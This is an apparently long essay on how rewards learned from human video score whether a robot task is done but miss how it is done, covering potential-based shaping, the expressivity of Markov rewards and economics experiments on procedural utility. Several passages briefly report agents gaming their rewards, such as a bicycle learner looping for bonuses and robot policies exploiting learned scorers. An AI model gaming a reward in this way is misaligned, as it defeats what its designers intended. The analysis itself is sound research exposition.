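# Final outcomes and preferences about how a task is carried out: what rewards learned from video miss

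## Outcome, manner, and how a video becomes a reward

In robot learning, a reward is a number that scores what a robot does, and training adjusts the robot's behaviour to increase that number. Engineers long wrote the scoring rule by hand for each task. Video is an easier source of rewards, because recordings of people opening drawers, wiping boards and setting tables exist in huge quantities, and researchers have worked out several ways to turn them into rewards. Those rewards mostly measure whether the task got done. People also care, at least sometimes, about how it got done, and the question is how much of what they want these rewards miss.

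A robot might have to carry a full cup of water across a table, with a laptop in the way, and set it on a plate. In one attempt, the robot carries the cup level and steadily around the laptop. In another, it moves fast with the cup tilted, straight over the keyboard, and spills some water on the table but none on the laptop. Both attempts end with the cup on the plate, and the last frames of the two recordings look nearly the same.

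A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next movement from its camera and sensor readings, and is now usually a large neural network. An attempt produces a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions, and a recorded attempt is called a rollout. *ROVE* (2026), a training method for a humanoid robot from the Chinese company XPENG, uses the standard set-up, in which each step of the trajectory earns a reward, the rewards add up to a return, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

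The goal condition is the test for whether the task counts as done, here "the cup is on the plate". *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), has a similar example in which the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open. Manner is how the robot carries out the task between its start and its end: the path, speed, force, order of steps, and conduct towards people nearby. Both carries meet the goal condition but differ in manner, so anyone who prefers the steady one has a process preference.

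Such preferences are common enough to measure. In *Shades of Success*, Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) scored simulated rollouts by how precisely the robot kept objects aligned during the task, and compared the scores with human judgments. When only successful rollouts were counted, the rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. A correlation that high would be unlikely if the judges considered all successes equally good.

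### Three ways to get a reward out of a video

One way to turn video into a reward is to compare images. Someone supplies a goal image showing the desired final scene, and a model estimates how far the current camera view is from it. This distance can be based on time rather than pixels. In *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022) trained on about 220,000 short clips of people handling objects. One version of their model learned to predict how many frames separate two images from the same clip, so its distance is roughly how long a person would take to get from one scene to the other. The robot gets more reward the closer its view is to the goal image. They list it as an advantage that the robot can outdo the people in the clips by finding shortcuts or moving faster. But a shortcut is a problem if it takes a full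 cup over a laptop.

Recent methods still base rewards on distance to a goal. *GORDON* (2026) takes videos that have no record of motor commands, turns them into graphs of the objects in the scene, and rewards the robot for getting closer to the goal states in those videos. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gets its goal footage from a video generator and rewards similarity to that footage.

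A success classifier takes one or more images, or a whole clip, and returns a yes or no, or a probability of yes, instead of measuring distance. In *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) trained one on crowd-sourced clips of people and a modest number of robot recordings. The model receives two videos, a person doing the task and the robot's attempt, and returns a score for whether both show the same task. Because it sees whole stretches of movement, it could in principle detect manner. But the training labels only name the activity, in templates such as "moving something closer to something", so a steady carry and a sloppy one get the same label.

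More recent classifiers often receive less visual input. *PAKT* (2026), which trains real robots on jobs such as inserting pegs and memory modules, feeds current wrist-camera images to a classifier and gives a reward of 1 whenever the output exceeds 0.85, otherwise 0. The classifier in *WoVR+* (2026) receives the current images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, with no actions and no history. Water that spilled earlier can affect its output only if the puddle is in view and the training examples made puddles relevant. *RoboJev* (2026) uses more input. It is a video evaluator, a model that takes a recording of an attempt and returns a verdict, a score or a comparison. Its input is the written instruction, ten evenly spaced frames and the final view from any extra cameras, and its output is a probability of success. In a twenty-second carry, the frames are about two seconds apart, so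 a short lurch over the keyboard can fall between them.

These three classifiers judge robot footage, so the link to videos of people is weaker here than with goal distance, but it remains. According to Liang and colleagues, the model in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learned from a mix of human and robot video. It returns a "done" signal and an estimate of the progress made over the last stretch. With this model and some human help during exploration, robots reached a 100 per cent success rate on four real-world tasks, but that rate measures only whether they met the goal conditions.

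The remaining method uses the order of frames to learn a progress score, which estimates how near the task is to completion. It assumes that in a recording of someone who succeeds, a later frame is closer to completion than an earlier one. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, find that much of the field relies on this assumption. It is appealing because nobody has to annotate the frames. Frame 60 of 100, for example, gets a progress score of about 0.6.

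In *PROGRESSOR*, Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on head-camera footage of people in their kitchens. Given three images (start, now and goal), the model estimates how far along the current view is, from 0 to 1, and how uncertain that estimate is. They then used the model to train a real robot arm from a batch of demonstrations, half of which were failures. In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) used a model that takes two frames and predicts the signed time between them, which is negative if the scene has moved backwards. Adding twenty videos of people to a single demonstration from the simulator raised success well above what either source gave alone.

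Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, criticize what they call the most common way to get a reward from human video, which is to measure the time left until the last frame. People hesitate or leave one task to do another, and these delays make all earlier frames look further from the goal than they are. A frame count also can't distinguish dawdling from care. Their own reward checks, at each step, whether points on the object move in the direction predicted by a model trained on human video. This gets only a little closer to measuring manner. The reward depends on the angle between predicted and observed motion and ignores the length, so a cup that slides in the right direction at triple speed gets the same reward for that step. A tilting cup might get less, since its points move away from the predicted direction.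 They also say that they aim to match the outcomes of human actions, not the actions themselves.

A terminal reward depends only on the state in which an attempt ends, so a success classifier applied to the last frame gives the two carries practically the same reward. More generally, an outcome-only reward gives the same total to all attempts with the same final state, regardless of manner. Progress scores give rewards throughout an attempt, but as Genua and colleagues point out, they describe how the attempt advances towards the goal rather than how the robot carries it out.

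These points don't apply to all reward models. Liang and colleagues sort 114 of them by the question each is used to answer, and one family is used to answer "which of these two is better?". Such a model can learn to favor smoothness or courtesy if the people who label its training pairs judge by those qualities. The clips of human activity described above have no such labels.

### Why the steady carry might be better

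Most people would pick the steady carry, but "it was done better" covers several different complaints, and they call for different repairs.

The water on the table is an effect that the attempt leaves behind and the goal condition doesn't check. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes nearly the same case. A reward can compute the distance to an object from measured positions, but cleanliness needs other evidence, and the reward doesn't protect anything it doesn't measure. Genua and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot fits a peg into a hole but pushes the box out of position while lining up the peg.

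This complaint is about the outcome, because the wet table is part of the final state. A longer goal condition ("the cup is on the plate, it is still full, and the table is dry") would catch the spill without referring to manner. But a goal image records only what one camera sees, and it may not show clear water on a pale table or a puddle behind the plate. A reward computed from the last frame may therefore fail to distinguish the two carries, even though an outcome-only reward with access to the full state could.

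The near miss over the laptop is harder, because no water hit the keyboard and the final state shows nothing wrong. People object to the risk, which is also a matter of outcomes, but over many attempts. If one fast carry in fifty ends with water in the laptop, the average loss per carry is a fiftieth of a laptop, even though most recordings look fine. Counting accidents is a slow way to find this out, since a batch of fifty such carries has about a 36 per cent chance of containing none. The success rate could also stay at 100 per cent throughout, because a robot that soaks the keyboard can still set the cup on the plate.

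One can instead measure how close a run came to breaking a requirement. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) describes a tool that checks simulated robot runs against written requirements and gives each run a signed margin. For a requirement that must hold throughout the run, the score is the smallest margin at any moment. If a cup may tilt by at most 20 degrees, a run with a worst tilt of 18 degrees scores +2, and one with a worst tilt of 25 degrees scores −5, whether or not anything spilled. A run that meets the goal condition but breaks a safety requirement is an unsafe success. Computing the margin requires the trajectory, or at least a good part of it, so even a complete description of the last frame is not enough.

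An attempt also uses up resources, chiefly time, energy and wear on the machine. Time is the only one of these that video rewards often count. *ROVE* deducts one point for nearly every step before the end, and 500 for an outright failure. The goal-image reward of Alakuijala and colleagues subtracts the remaining distance at every step, so arriving early gives a higher total reward. These rewards are not strictly outcome-only, because they include a process preference for speed. In the example of the table with the laptop, that preference favours the wrong carry.

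Energy and wear are a different matter, since a video of a person contains no readings of force or torque. Mensah and Kress-Gazit show what a requirement of this kind looks like for a robot that puts a bowl in a drawer: no contact force of 140 newtons or more, and no command to the wrist joints above 12 newton metres. In a simulator such numbers are there for the asking, and *Physical AI* mentions a hand-written reward for walking robots with terms for effort, collisions and contact. (One could file a worn gearbox under outcomes as well. The line isn't sharp, and for the design of a reward it matters more that no camera shows the gearbox.)

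The next reason is the people in the room. Someone typing on that laptop flinches when a full cup swings over her hands. Someone else wants to reach across the table but has to wait, unsure whether the robot is about to hand him the cup or put it down. A movement's legibility is how early and how surely an onlooker can tell what it is aimed at, and the fast carry may well be less legible. The fright, delay and confusion are over by the last frame, so the final state doesn't show them unless one counts people's memories as part of it. Human annotators can supply some of what is missing. Zhang and colleagues credit them with noticing things like acceptable contact and unspoken preferences about behaviour, which are hard to infer from elapsed time or measured state, but add that such dense annotation is expensive, subjective and difficult to scale.

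Finally, someone may value the procedure for itself. The test is whether they would still prefer that the robot go around the laptop if there were no spill, no risk, no difference in time or wear, and nobody watching. A person who thinks you just don't carry drinks over other people's work might still care about the procedure, as might a host who wants guests to get their cups before the family. Clean cases are hard to find among household chores, because most rules about the order of steps turn out to have a practical reason. Asking people to choose between the two recordings doesn't show whether they value the procedure for itself, because a viewer may pick the steady carry out of concern for the table, the laptop, or the woman typing, and the choice looks the same in the data.

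## What final images and progress scores can and cannot rank

If the steady carry and the fast carry end in the same image, no reward computed from that image alone can rank one above the other, however large the model, because the image doesn't show how the two attempts differed.

Better labels don't help either. Suppose people watch both carries in full and rate the steady one 9 out of 10 and the fast one 3, and a network learns to predict these ratings from the last frame alone. If the two kinds of carry are equally common, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 6 for both. The network learns the average rating of attempts that end this way, so it can't rank the steady carry above the fast one.

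The exception is when the manner leaves a visible mark, such as the spilled water, and the reward gives that mark some weight. That weight is difficult to choose. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) repeats an older remark that it is hard to set a meaningful penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. The scuff would show in the final image, but if a robot drops a fork, picks it up and lays it beside the plate, the image shows no sign of the drop.

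A final image can show by accident which path the robot took. An arm that passed over the laptop may stop at a different angle from one that went around it, and a classifier might respond to the angle. This signal is unreliable because the difference disappears if the robot returns to its resting position before the camera takes the last frame.

### Progress paid as a change in score

Progress rewards score every step, so they could distinguish between different ways of reaching the same outcome. Whether they do depends on how the step rewards add up, which is a clear problem for a well-known reward learned from human video.

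Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained an image encoder on Ego4D, a large collection of videos of people. Their method (VIP for short) treats each stretch of video as the record of somebody heading for its last frame, and during training every frame other than that goal costs one point. The distance between two encoded images therefore stands for time, as in the reward of Alakuijala and colleagues, except that distant steps count for less. The score of a camera image o, given a goal image g, is

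S(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

where φ(o) is the list of numbers that the encoder returns for o, and the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. The score is zero at the goal and negative everywhere else. The reward for one step is the change in this score, from the frame before the step to the frame after it:

R = S(o_next; g) − S(o_now; g)

The robot gains when it comes closer to the goal image and loses when it moves away. Over three steps, with S₀ for the score at the start, the rewards add up to

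(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + (S₃ − S₂) = S₃ − S₀

When the rewards are summed, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the first and last scores. The total is therefore the same as a single reward given at the end, no matter how many steps it is spread across.

Most training also discounts, which means that a reward t steps into the attempt counts only γ^t times its face value, for some γ slightly below 1. The cancellation is still exact if each step pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. Over three steps:

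(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The first bracket adds γΦ(s_1), the second subtracts it, and the later intermediate terms cancel in the same way. For an attempt of T steps, the total is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), which *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives as the exact amount that such a term adds to the attempt's other rewards. Two attempts of equal length with the same start and end therefore get the same total from this term, no matter what happens in between.

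Suppose two attempts at a task take five steps each. In the first, the progress score rises evenly: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1. In the second, it drops at the second step and then recovers: 0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 1. These are the totals under four reward rules.

| Payment rule | Even attempt | Attempt with a setback |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score, no discounting | 1 | 1 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with γ = 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
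| Change in score, later steps discounted at 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.978 |
| Raw score after each step, no discounting | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The second row is 0.99 to the fifth power, since the potential is 0 at the start and 1 at the end. The attempts do differ at individual steps. The second attempt loses 0.201 at the setback but regains all of it during the recovery.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed this form for a different purpose. Engineers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn, a practice called reward shaping, but these rewards can distort what it learns. An agent learning to ride a bicycle, with a bonus for progress towards its goal, learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus forever. If the extra reward is a difference of potentials, single steps around a loop may still earn something, but no policy can raise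 its total by looping, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a term never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other kind of added term may change them unless one assumes more about the environment.

This property suits shaping, where the designer's own reward defines the task and the potential only speeds up learning. If the designer's reward already penalizes a path over the laptop, a progress bonus of this form leaves that penalty intact. But when the progress score is the only reward, it also has to define the task, and a term that can't change how two ways of doing the task are ranked can't provide that ranking on its own. A term meant to change which way is best can't have this form, so the guarantee no longer applies.

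If attempts never ended, a pure progress reward couldn't rank success above failure, or one success above another, because γ^T Φ(s_T) would shrink to zero and every policy would get the same return, −Φ(s_0). It prefers finishing only because real attempts stop, which leaves the potential of the final state in the sum. Shaping theorists treat this leftover term as a nuisance. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) calls it a bias, and a standard fix sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only the goal earns a reward, this fix gives all attempts that miss the goal the same return, so the learner can't tell from its returns how close it came. When a video reward is used alone, the fix would remove the final state's potential, which is the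 only thing the reward measures.

VIP's reward is the plain change in score, without the γ inside, so under discounting the cancellation is slightly incomplete. Ma and colleagues themselves split their formula into two parts:

R = (1 − γ)S(o_next; g) + [γS(o_next; g) − S(o_now; g)]

The bracketed part is a shaping term and cancels as before. Since the score is zero at the goal, this part gives the same total to all attempts that reach the goal image from the same start, whatever their length. The other part is a small penalty at every step for still being some distance from the goal. This penalty is a process preference for getting close early, so a robot that takes the short way over the laptop does well on it. It accounts for the 0.002 difference between the two attempts in the third row of the table.

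### Progress paid as a raw score

If the robot's reward at each step is its progress score, rather than the change in that score, the intermediate scores no longer cancel. The total reward then depends on how the robot carries out the task, although nobody decided which way should score higher. In the last row of the table, two attempts end in the same place after the same number of steps, but one gets 3.0 and the other 2.8.

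The larger effect is on time. Suppose that an attempt ends as soon as the cup is on the plate. A robot that reaches 0.8 after four steps, holds the cup just above the plate for ten more and then sets it down collects 2.0 + 8.0 + 1.0 = 11.0, against 3.0 for the robot that simply finishes. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of this with repeated per-step bonuses in general: they can favour longer attempts and put off the end. (A bonus paid once for reaching a milestone doesn't pile up, but it can still change which attempt comes out ahead.)

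Suppose instead that every attempt lasts twenty steps, and the robot keeps collecting 1 per step after the cup is down. The even attempt gets 3.0 + 15.0 = 18.0, while one that takes ten equal steps to reach the plate gets 5.5 + 10.0 = 15.5. The same score now favors the faster attempt. Whether the robot learns to rush or to dawdle therefore depends on when the software resets the scene, a setting few people would think of as a choice about how the task is done.

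*Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to put the frames of demonstration videos in the right order. The network gives each frame a number p between 0 and 1, the estimated chance that the frame shows an advance over the start, and the robot receives a reward based on p in every state it visits. In the paper's derivation, the reward is the logarithm of p, which is negative, so each extra step lowers the total. In the finished method, it is p times a positive factor, so each extra step raises the total. If attempts end on success, the first version therefore rewards finishing sooner and the second rewards taking longer.

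The positive factor deliberately makes the reward depend partly on how the task is done. Yang and colleagues found that a policy trained on p alone would exploit it by seeking out scenes unlike the demonstrations, where the network's estimates are too high. They therefore trained a second network to tell demonstration frames from the robot's own, and they scale up the reward for frames that could pass as demonstrations. If every demonstrator took the cup around the laptop, frames with the cup above the keyboard would stand out, and the robot would earn less for them. This is a real preference about process, but a crude one, because any departure from the demonstrations lowers the reward, even if it is an improvement, and a still frame of a cup in mid-air doesn't show how fast the cup is moving.

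### Scores that respond to manner by accident

Learned scores don't measure progress alone. People keep full cups level while carrying them, so a network trained on videos of them may give a low score to a frame with a tilted cup because the videos never show one halfway through a successful carry. The score would then penalize tilting even though nobody specified that penalty.

When the reward is the change in score, tilting a cup hardly lowers the total reward, even if the scorer detects every tilt perfectly, as long as the cup is upright in the last frame. Say the score falls by 0.2 while the cup is tilted. The robot loses 0.2 when it tips the cup and gets 0.2 back when it rights it. If the reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the score, the net loss is exactly zero. With a plain change in score and γ = 0.99, a ten-step tilt lowers the total by about 0.019, because the later gain is discounted.

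It does help with raw scores, because the robot loses 0.2 at every step while the tilt lasts. But this also penalizes behavior that people like. If a robot draws back its arm so that someone can reach across the table, it moves the cup away from the plate and its progress score falls. The drop from 0.3 to 0.1 in the second attempt above could come from a fumble or from making room for someone, and the total would be 2.8 either way.

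Accidental sensitivity is also a poor training signal, because it depends on correlations in the videos, and a policy under training will find cases where they don't hold. Ma and colleagues saw a form of this when they compared image encoders. With a standard planner, rewards from VIP solved about 30 per cent of the tasks, rising to about 45 per cent when the planner could search more. The rival encoders did worse with more search, which Ma and colleagues put down to reward hacking, meaning that the robot found ways to raise the reward without doing the task. Those rewards failed to measure even the outcome, which they were designed for, so it would be surprising if an unplanned sensitivity to manner held up better. Algebra can't establish how strongly trained scorers respond to manner in practice, so this has to be measured.

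The objection is stronger when the scorer receives more than a single frame. A video evaluator that takes the whole recording can give different scores to two attempts with identical last frames, and the cancellation doesn't remove that difference. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends potentials from the current state to an arbitrary set of variables, which can include everything that has happened so far. The rewards still telescope, leaving the potential of the final history minus that of the starting point, but the steady carry and the fast carry have different histories and so can receive different totals. A reward for changes in score can therefore express a process preference if the score is based on the recording so far rather than only the current frame.

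### Rewards with a memory

The same method lets a terminal reward express any process preference over a finite list of trajectories. If the state at each moment includes a record of all earlier states and actions, two different trajectories never end in the same state. The reward for each final state can then be set according to its trajectory's place in any given ranking, with or without ties. If there is discounting, dividing the reward by γ^T cancels it.

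(This makes the word "outcome" slippery, since a final state that includes the route makes every reward an outcome-only reward. The economist Amartya Sen argued for something like that fuller notion of outcome. Elsewhere in the discussion of robots, the final state means the state of the room.)

Keeping a complete record of each attempt makes learning harder because there are so many possible histories. With just two distinguishable options per step, there are about a million after twenty steps, and a learner would see most of them at most once. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason to doubt that rewards on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

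But most process preferences need far less memory. A single bit, "the cup has been above the laptop", is enough to rank the two carries. Mensah and Kress-Gazit's signed margin isn't a sum over steps, but it requires remembering only one number, the lowest margin so far. A reward machine is a general way to add this kind of memory. It has a small set of memory states, rules for moving between them as events occur, and a reward that depends on the move. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including reward machines. A reward machine can express everything an ordinary reward can, and can also make the reward depend on a finite number of features of the history.

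The standard reward in the field is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Although it ignores earlier steps, it can capture much more than a final image does. For example, it can penalize every step above the laptop, excessive torque, or speed. In the five-step example, a penalty equal to the square of each change in score adds up to 0.20 for the even attempt and 0.46 for the one with a setback, so even a crude penalty on jerky progress separates them.

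Abel and colleagues tried such a reward in a small grid world with a goal square, a fire square and a floor on which 35 per cent of moves slip to the side. The usual reward is +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. They wanted the agent to follow either of two extremely cautious policies. In squares next to the fire, these policies never move in a direction where a slip could end in the fire, and they rely on slips to make progress. Their algorithm produced a Markov reward for this behaviour, and a standard learning method quickly found one of the two policies with it. With the usual reward, the same method settled on slightly different behaviour, averaged over 50 runs. The usual reward is based on outcomes and makes a different degree of caution optimal.

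There are process preferences that no Markov reward can express, however. One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction. Any direction will do, as long as it sticks to it. The smallest version of the problem has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one of the states. Suppose for simplicity that the robot passes through the two states in turn. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards for the same two actions in the second. The totals are:

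- acceptable: a₁ + γb₂, and a₂ + γb₁
- unacceptable: a₁ + γb₁, and a₂ + γb₂

Each line adds up to a₁ + a₂ + γ(b₁ + b₂). So the two acceptable totals can't both be higher than the two unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. If both acceptable patterns are optimal, the unacceptable ones are optimal too.

This puzzle can arise in realistic tasks. A robot that meets two people in a corridor, one after the other, should probably keep to the same side for both. Either side is fine, but switching sides confuses everybody. (If you swap the names of the sides at the second person, it is the same puzzle.) The right choice at the second person depends on what the robot did at the first, and if the state records only where the robot is now, the reward cannot depend on that earlier choice.

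Abel and colleagues tested how common such cases are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, with 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that made exactly those policies optimal, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They conclude that inexpressible tasks aren't just manufactured corner cases. That seems right, but people don't pick their preferences at random, and the experiment doesn't show how often a household preference has this structure. Some of the failures also come from requiring all acceptable policies to be equally good. Suppose there are two states with two actions each, and the only forbidden policy takes the second action in both states. No Markov reward makes the other three policies exactly equal and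 the forbidden one worse. If they only need to be better than the forbidden one, a small penalty for the second action in each state is enough.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reply to these counterexamples. (Abel and Dabney are among the authors of both papers.) The hypothesis in the title, due to the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some reward. They start from preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories. If these satisfy the four classical axioms of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous, then there is a function u that gives each history a number such that people prefer whatever has the higher expected u. The reward for a new step t after a history h can then simply be the change:

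r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

The rewards again form a telescoping sum. They add up to u of the complete history, so they represent the preference exactly. VIP's rewards telescope in the same way, but their total doesn't reflect how the task is carried out, because VIP's score depends on the current frame instead of the whole attempt.

A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom. Roughly, putting the same step in front of two histories may weaken the preference between them but may not reverse it. The two-state task breaks this rule because people want whichever action was not just taken. (The other counterexample that Bowling and colleagues discuss fails for a different reason. It requires a preference between two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches, so their histories are identical.) For preferences that depend on earlier steps, they propose a richer state, and they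 cite follow-up work by Abel in which a simple state-construction procedure resolves the two-state counterexample. In the corridor, one bit recording whether the first person was passed on the left is enough.

The reply is convincing that rewards can express the corridor preference and that the failure comes from a state that omits something people care about. But the fifth condition is hard to justify as an axiom of rationality, since wanting a robot to keep to one side is reasonable and satisfies the first four. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that the history-based reward in their general construction needs complete memory and may not be computable for an agent or outside observer with limited resources. They also consider the case in which the designer observes more than the agent does, which is close to what happens when a model with access to the full recording scores a robot that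 acts on its current camera view.

Some requirements concern how often a policy fails, which even a complete recording of one attempt can't show. Suppose the owner of the laptop wants the robot to spill on at most one carry in a hundred, and doesn't care about any improvement beyond that. Subramani and colleagues prove that no function that scores single trajectories can express this type of objective when policies are compared by their expected score. To discourage spills at all, the function must give a lower score to a trajectory with a spill, and then a policy that spills once in a thousand carries scores better than one that spills once in a hundred. Other formalisms can express such requirements, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive ones on their list can't be optimized in general. They also note that many methods for learning rewards assume a Markov reward.

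## Experiments on whether people value a procedure apart from its result

A reward with enough memory can express almost any preference about how someone does a task, but we need evidence about people to know whether they still have such preferences once the practical reasons are gone. Someone who likes a laptop to be carried steadily may only be worried about the laptop. Experimenters can test for this by keeping the result the same, changing the procedure, and seeing whether people still care. Economists and psychologists have done this for decades, mostly with money, lotteries and work targets.

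Much of the vocabulary comes from Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), which distinguishes a culmination outcome, the end result alone, from a comprehensive outcome, which also covers how the result came about, including who made the choice. His example is a garden party where one chair is clearly the most comfortable. You would be delighted if the host led you to it, but if you have to choose for yourself, you may take a worse one. You would end up in the same seat whether you took the best chair yourself or the host led you to it, so a ranking of culmination outcomes can't explain why you welcome being led to it but avoid taking it.

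Sen has a similar example about fruit. A guest prefers mangoes to apples but won't take the last mango from the basket, though she is pleased if someone insists she take it. She looks inconsistent to an observer who records only which fruit she eats, because she takes a mango when there are two but an apple when there is only one mango, even though both fruits are available each time. Sen thinks she may still be maximizing, as long as her ranking covers comprehensive outcomes. In these terms, a process preference is a preference between two comprehensive outcomes that share a culmination outcome.

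### Can any preference be turned into one about outcomes?

If an outcome can include how it came about, a preference about process may just be a preference about outcomes. In debates over moral theories, philosophers call this kind of redescription consequentializing. Under consequentialism, acts are judged by how good their consequences are. Under some other theories, you must keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good. *Structures of Normative Theories* (Dreier, 1993) and *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (Portmore, 2007) describe how to rewrite such a theory by counting whatever it treats as relevant among the consequences, then ranking the consequences to match. Breaking your promise then leads to a worse outcome, from your point of view, than keeping it.

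The guest at the garden party likewise prefers "sitting in a worse chair without having grabbed the best one" to "sitting in the best chair after grabbing it", so she cares about outcomes after all. Since we can reword any process preference this way, the claim that people value procedures apart from results starts to look like a matter of wording.

Campbell Brown (2011) argues in *Consequentialize This* that some moral theories can't be reproduced by ranking outcomes. One example is a theory that in some situations makes every available act wrong. No ranking can reproduce this, because if an act is right whenever no alternative has better consequences, any finite set of options contains at least one right act. A single ranking shared by everyone also can't reproduce the rule that each person must not lie, even to stop two others from lying. These exceptions matter little here, because a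 preference for steady carrying involves no moral dilemma and a single ranking can easily capture it.

A better approach is to accept the redescription and ask a narrower question. An experimenter can decide in advance what counts as the material result, such as a sum of money or a flight itinerary, keep it the same in both conditions, and vary only how it comes about. If people then choose differently, or pay to get one procedure, a record of material results leaves out something they care about, whether we call the missing part a procedure or a piece of a fuller outcome.

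A second objection, which is empirical and harder to answer, is that people may value good procedures because they often predict good results. A boss who asks your opinion today may give you a better shift next month, and a shop that serves you with care now may do so again. Anyone who likes a procedure for that reason has a preference about later results. Some experiments rule out this explanation much better than others.

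### Deciding for oneself

People often want to make a decision themselves, usually for the good practical reason that they know best what they want. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated this reason from the value people place on making the decision itself. Participants played in pairs, one as principal and one as agent. Whoever held the decision right chose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made success likelier. The principal could keep the right or hand it over, and she set the minimum effort the agent had to choose for her to hand it over. The agent chose without seeing this threshold, so the principal couldn't get more effort by setting it high. Her best policy was to set it at the point where keeping control and giving it up were worth the same to her.

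Keeping control and giving it up each amount to a gamble with known chances and payoffs. In a second part of the experiment, the same principals priced these gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision right attached. On average, they valued the lottery from giving up control 16.7 per cent more than the one from keeping it. The two values would have matched if principals cared only about results. In round numbers, a principal who valued the control lottery at 60 had been willing to give up control only for a lottery she valued at 70, so she sacrificed 10 to decide for herself.

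This design addresses the worry about later benefits well, because the lottery already includes everything that control could do for the principal's earnings. It addresses confusion less well, because a principal who misunderstands the threshold and states a demanding figure, as if bargaining, can't be distinguished in the data from one who likes being in charge.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) supports the same conclusion with a quite different design. Participants could bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's, and they separately reported how likely each answer was to be right. Given these beliefs, they would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time, but they did so 64.9 per cent of the time. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings to keep control.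 Overconfidence can't easily explain the gap, because the 56.4 per cent already reflects any inflated belief in one's own answer.

Not everyone values control for its own sake. When later experimenters gave the decision right to teams, teams that decided smoothly valued it much less than individuals did, and often not significantly more than zero, while teams that had conflicts over their decisions valued it very highly. So the premium depends on what deciding is like for the people who do it. That is at least consistent with a preference about process, but no single figure applies to everybody.

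Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes mostly from surveys of happiness. *Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2004) defines procedural utility as the well-being people get from a process itself, apart from its outcomes. One of its comparisons uses the Swiss cantons, which differ in how easily citizens can force a referendum. Among more than 6,000 residents, those in cantons with stronger popular rights reported being more satisfied with their lives. The association was weaker for foreign residents, who live with the same roads, schools and taxes but can't vote. Frey and colleagues attribute the difference to the value of having a say.

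This is a clever way to hold results fixed without an experiment, but Swiss voters may choose policies that suit Swiss voters, in which case the two groups don't get equally good results. The problem is more obvious in their other main example, that self-employed people report more satisfaction with their work than employees with similar pay and hours. People who start businesses differ from people who don't, and many of them hope to earn more later, which may be why they are more satisfied. The surveys make it more plausible that the laboratory findings carry over to ordinary life, but they can't establish on their own that people value the procedure itself.

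### Fair draws and loaded ones

A mother has one sweet and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. The economist Mark Machina (1989) used this example against the classical axioms of rational choice, which the reply to the puzzles about Markov rewards relied on. Under these axioms, a gamble between two equally good results can't be better than both. Her preference satisfies the axioms if "Ann gets the sweet after a fair toss" counts as a different result from "Ann gets the sweet", which is another example of consequentializing.

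According to Sugden and Wang, economists now widely accept that people may find the same degree of inequality more or less acceptable depending on the procedure that led to it. In *Fair Procedures*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) tested this with two kinds of game. In the first, two players both gain if they agree, but each prefers a different agreement. One proposes and the other accepts or refuses. The experimenters added another possible proposal, either an even allocation or an unbiased lottery. Responders accepted and refused in a similar pattern whichever one they added, even though the lottery was bound to leave the players with unequal payoffs.

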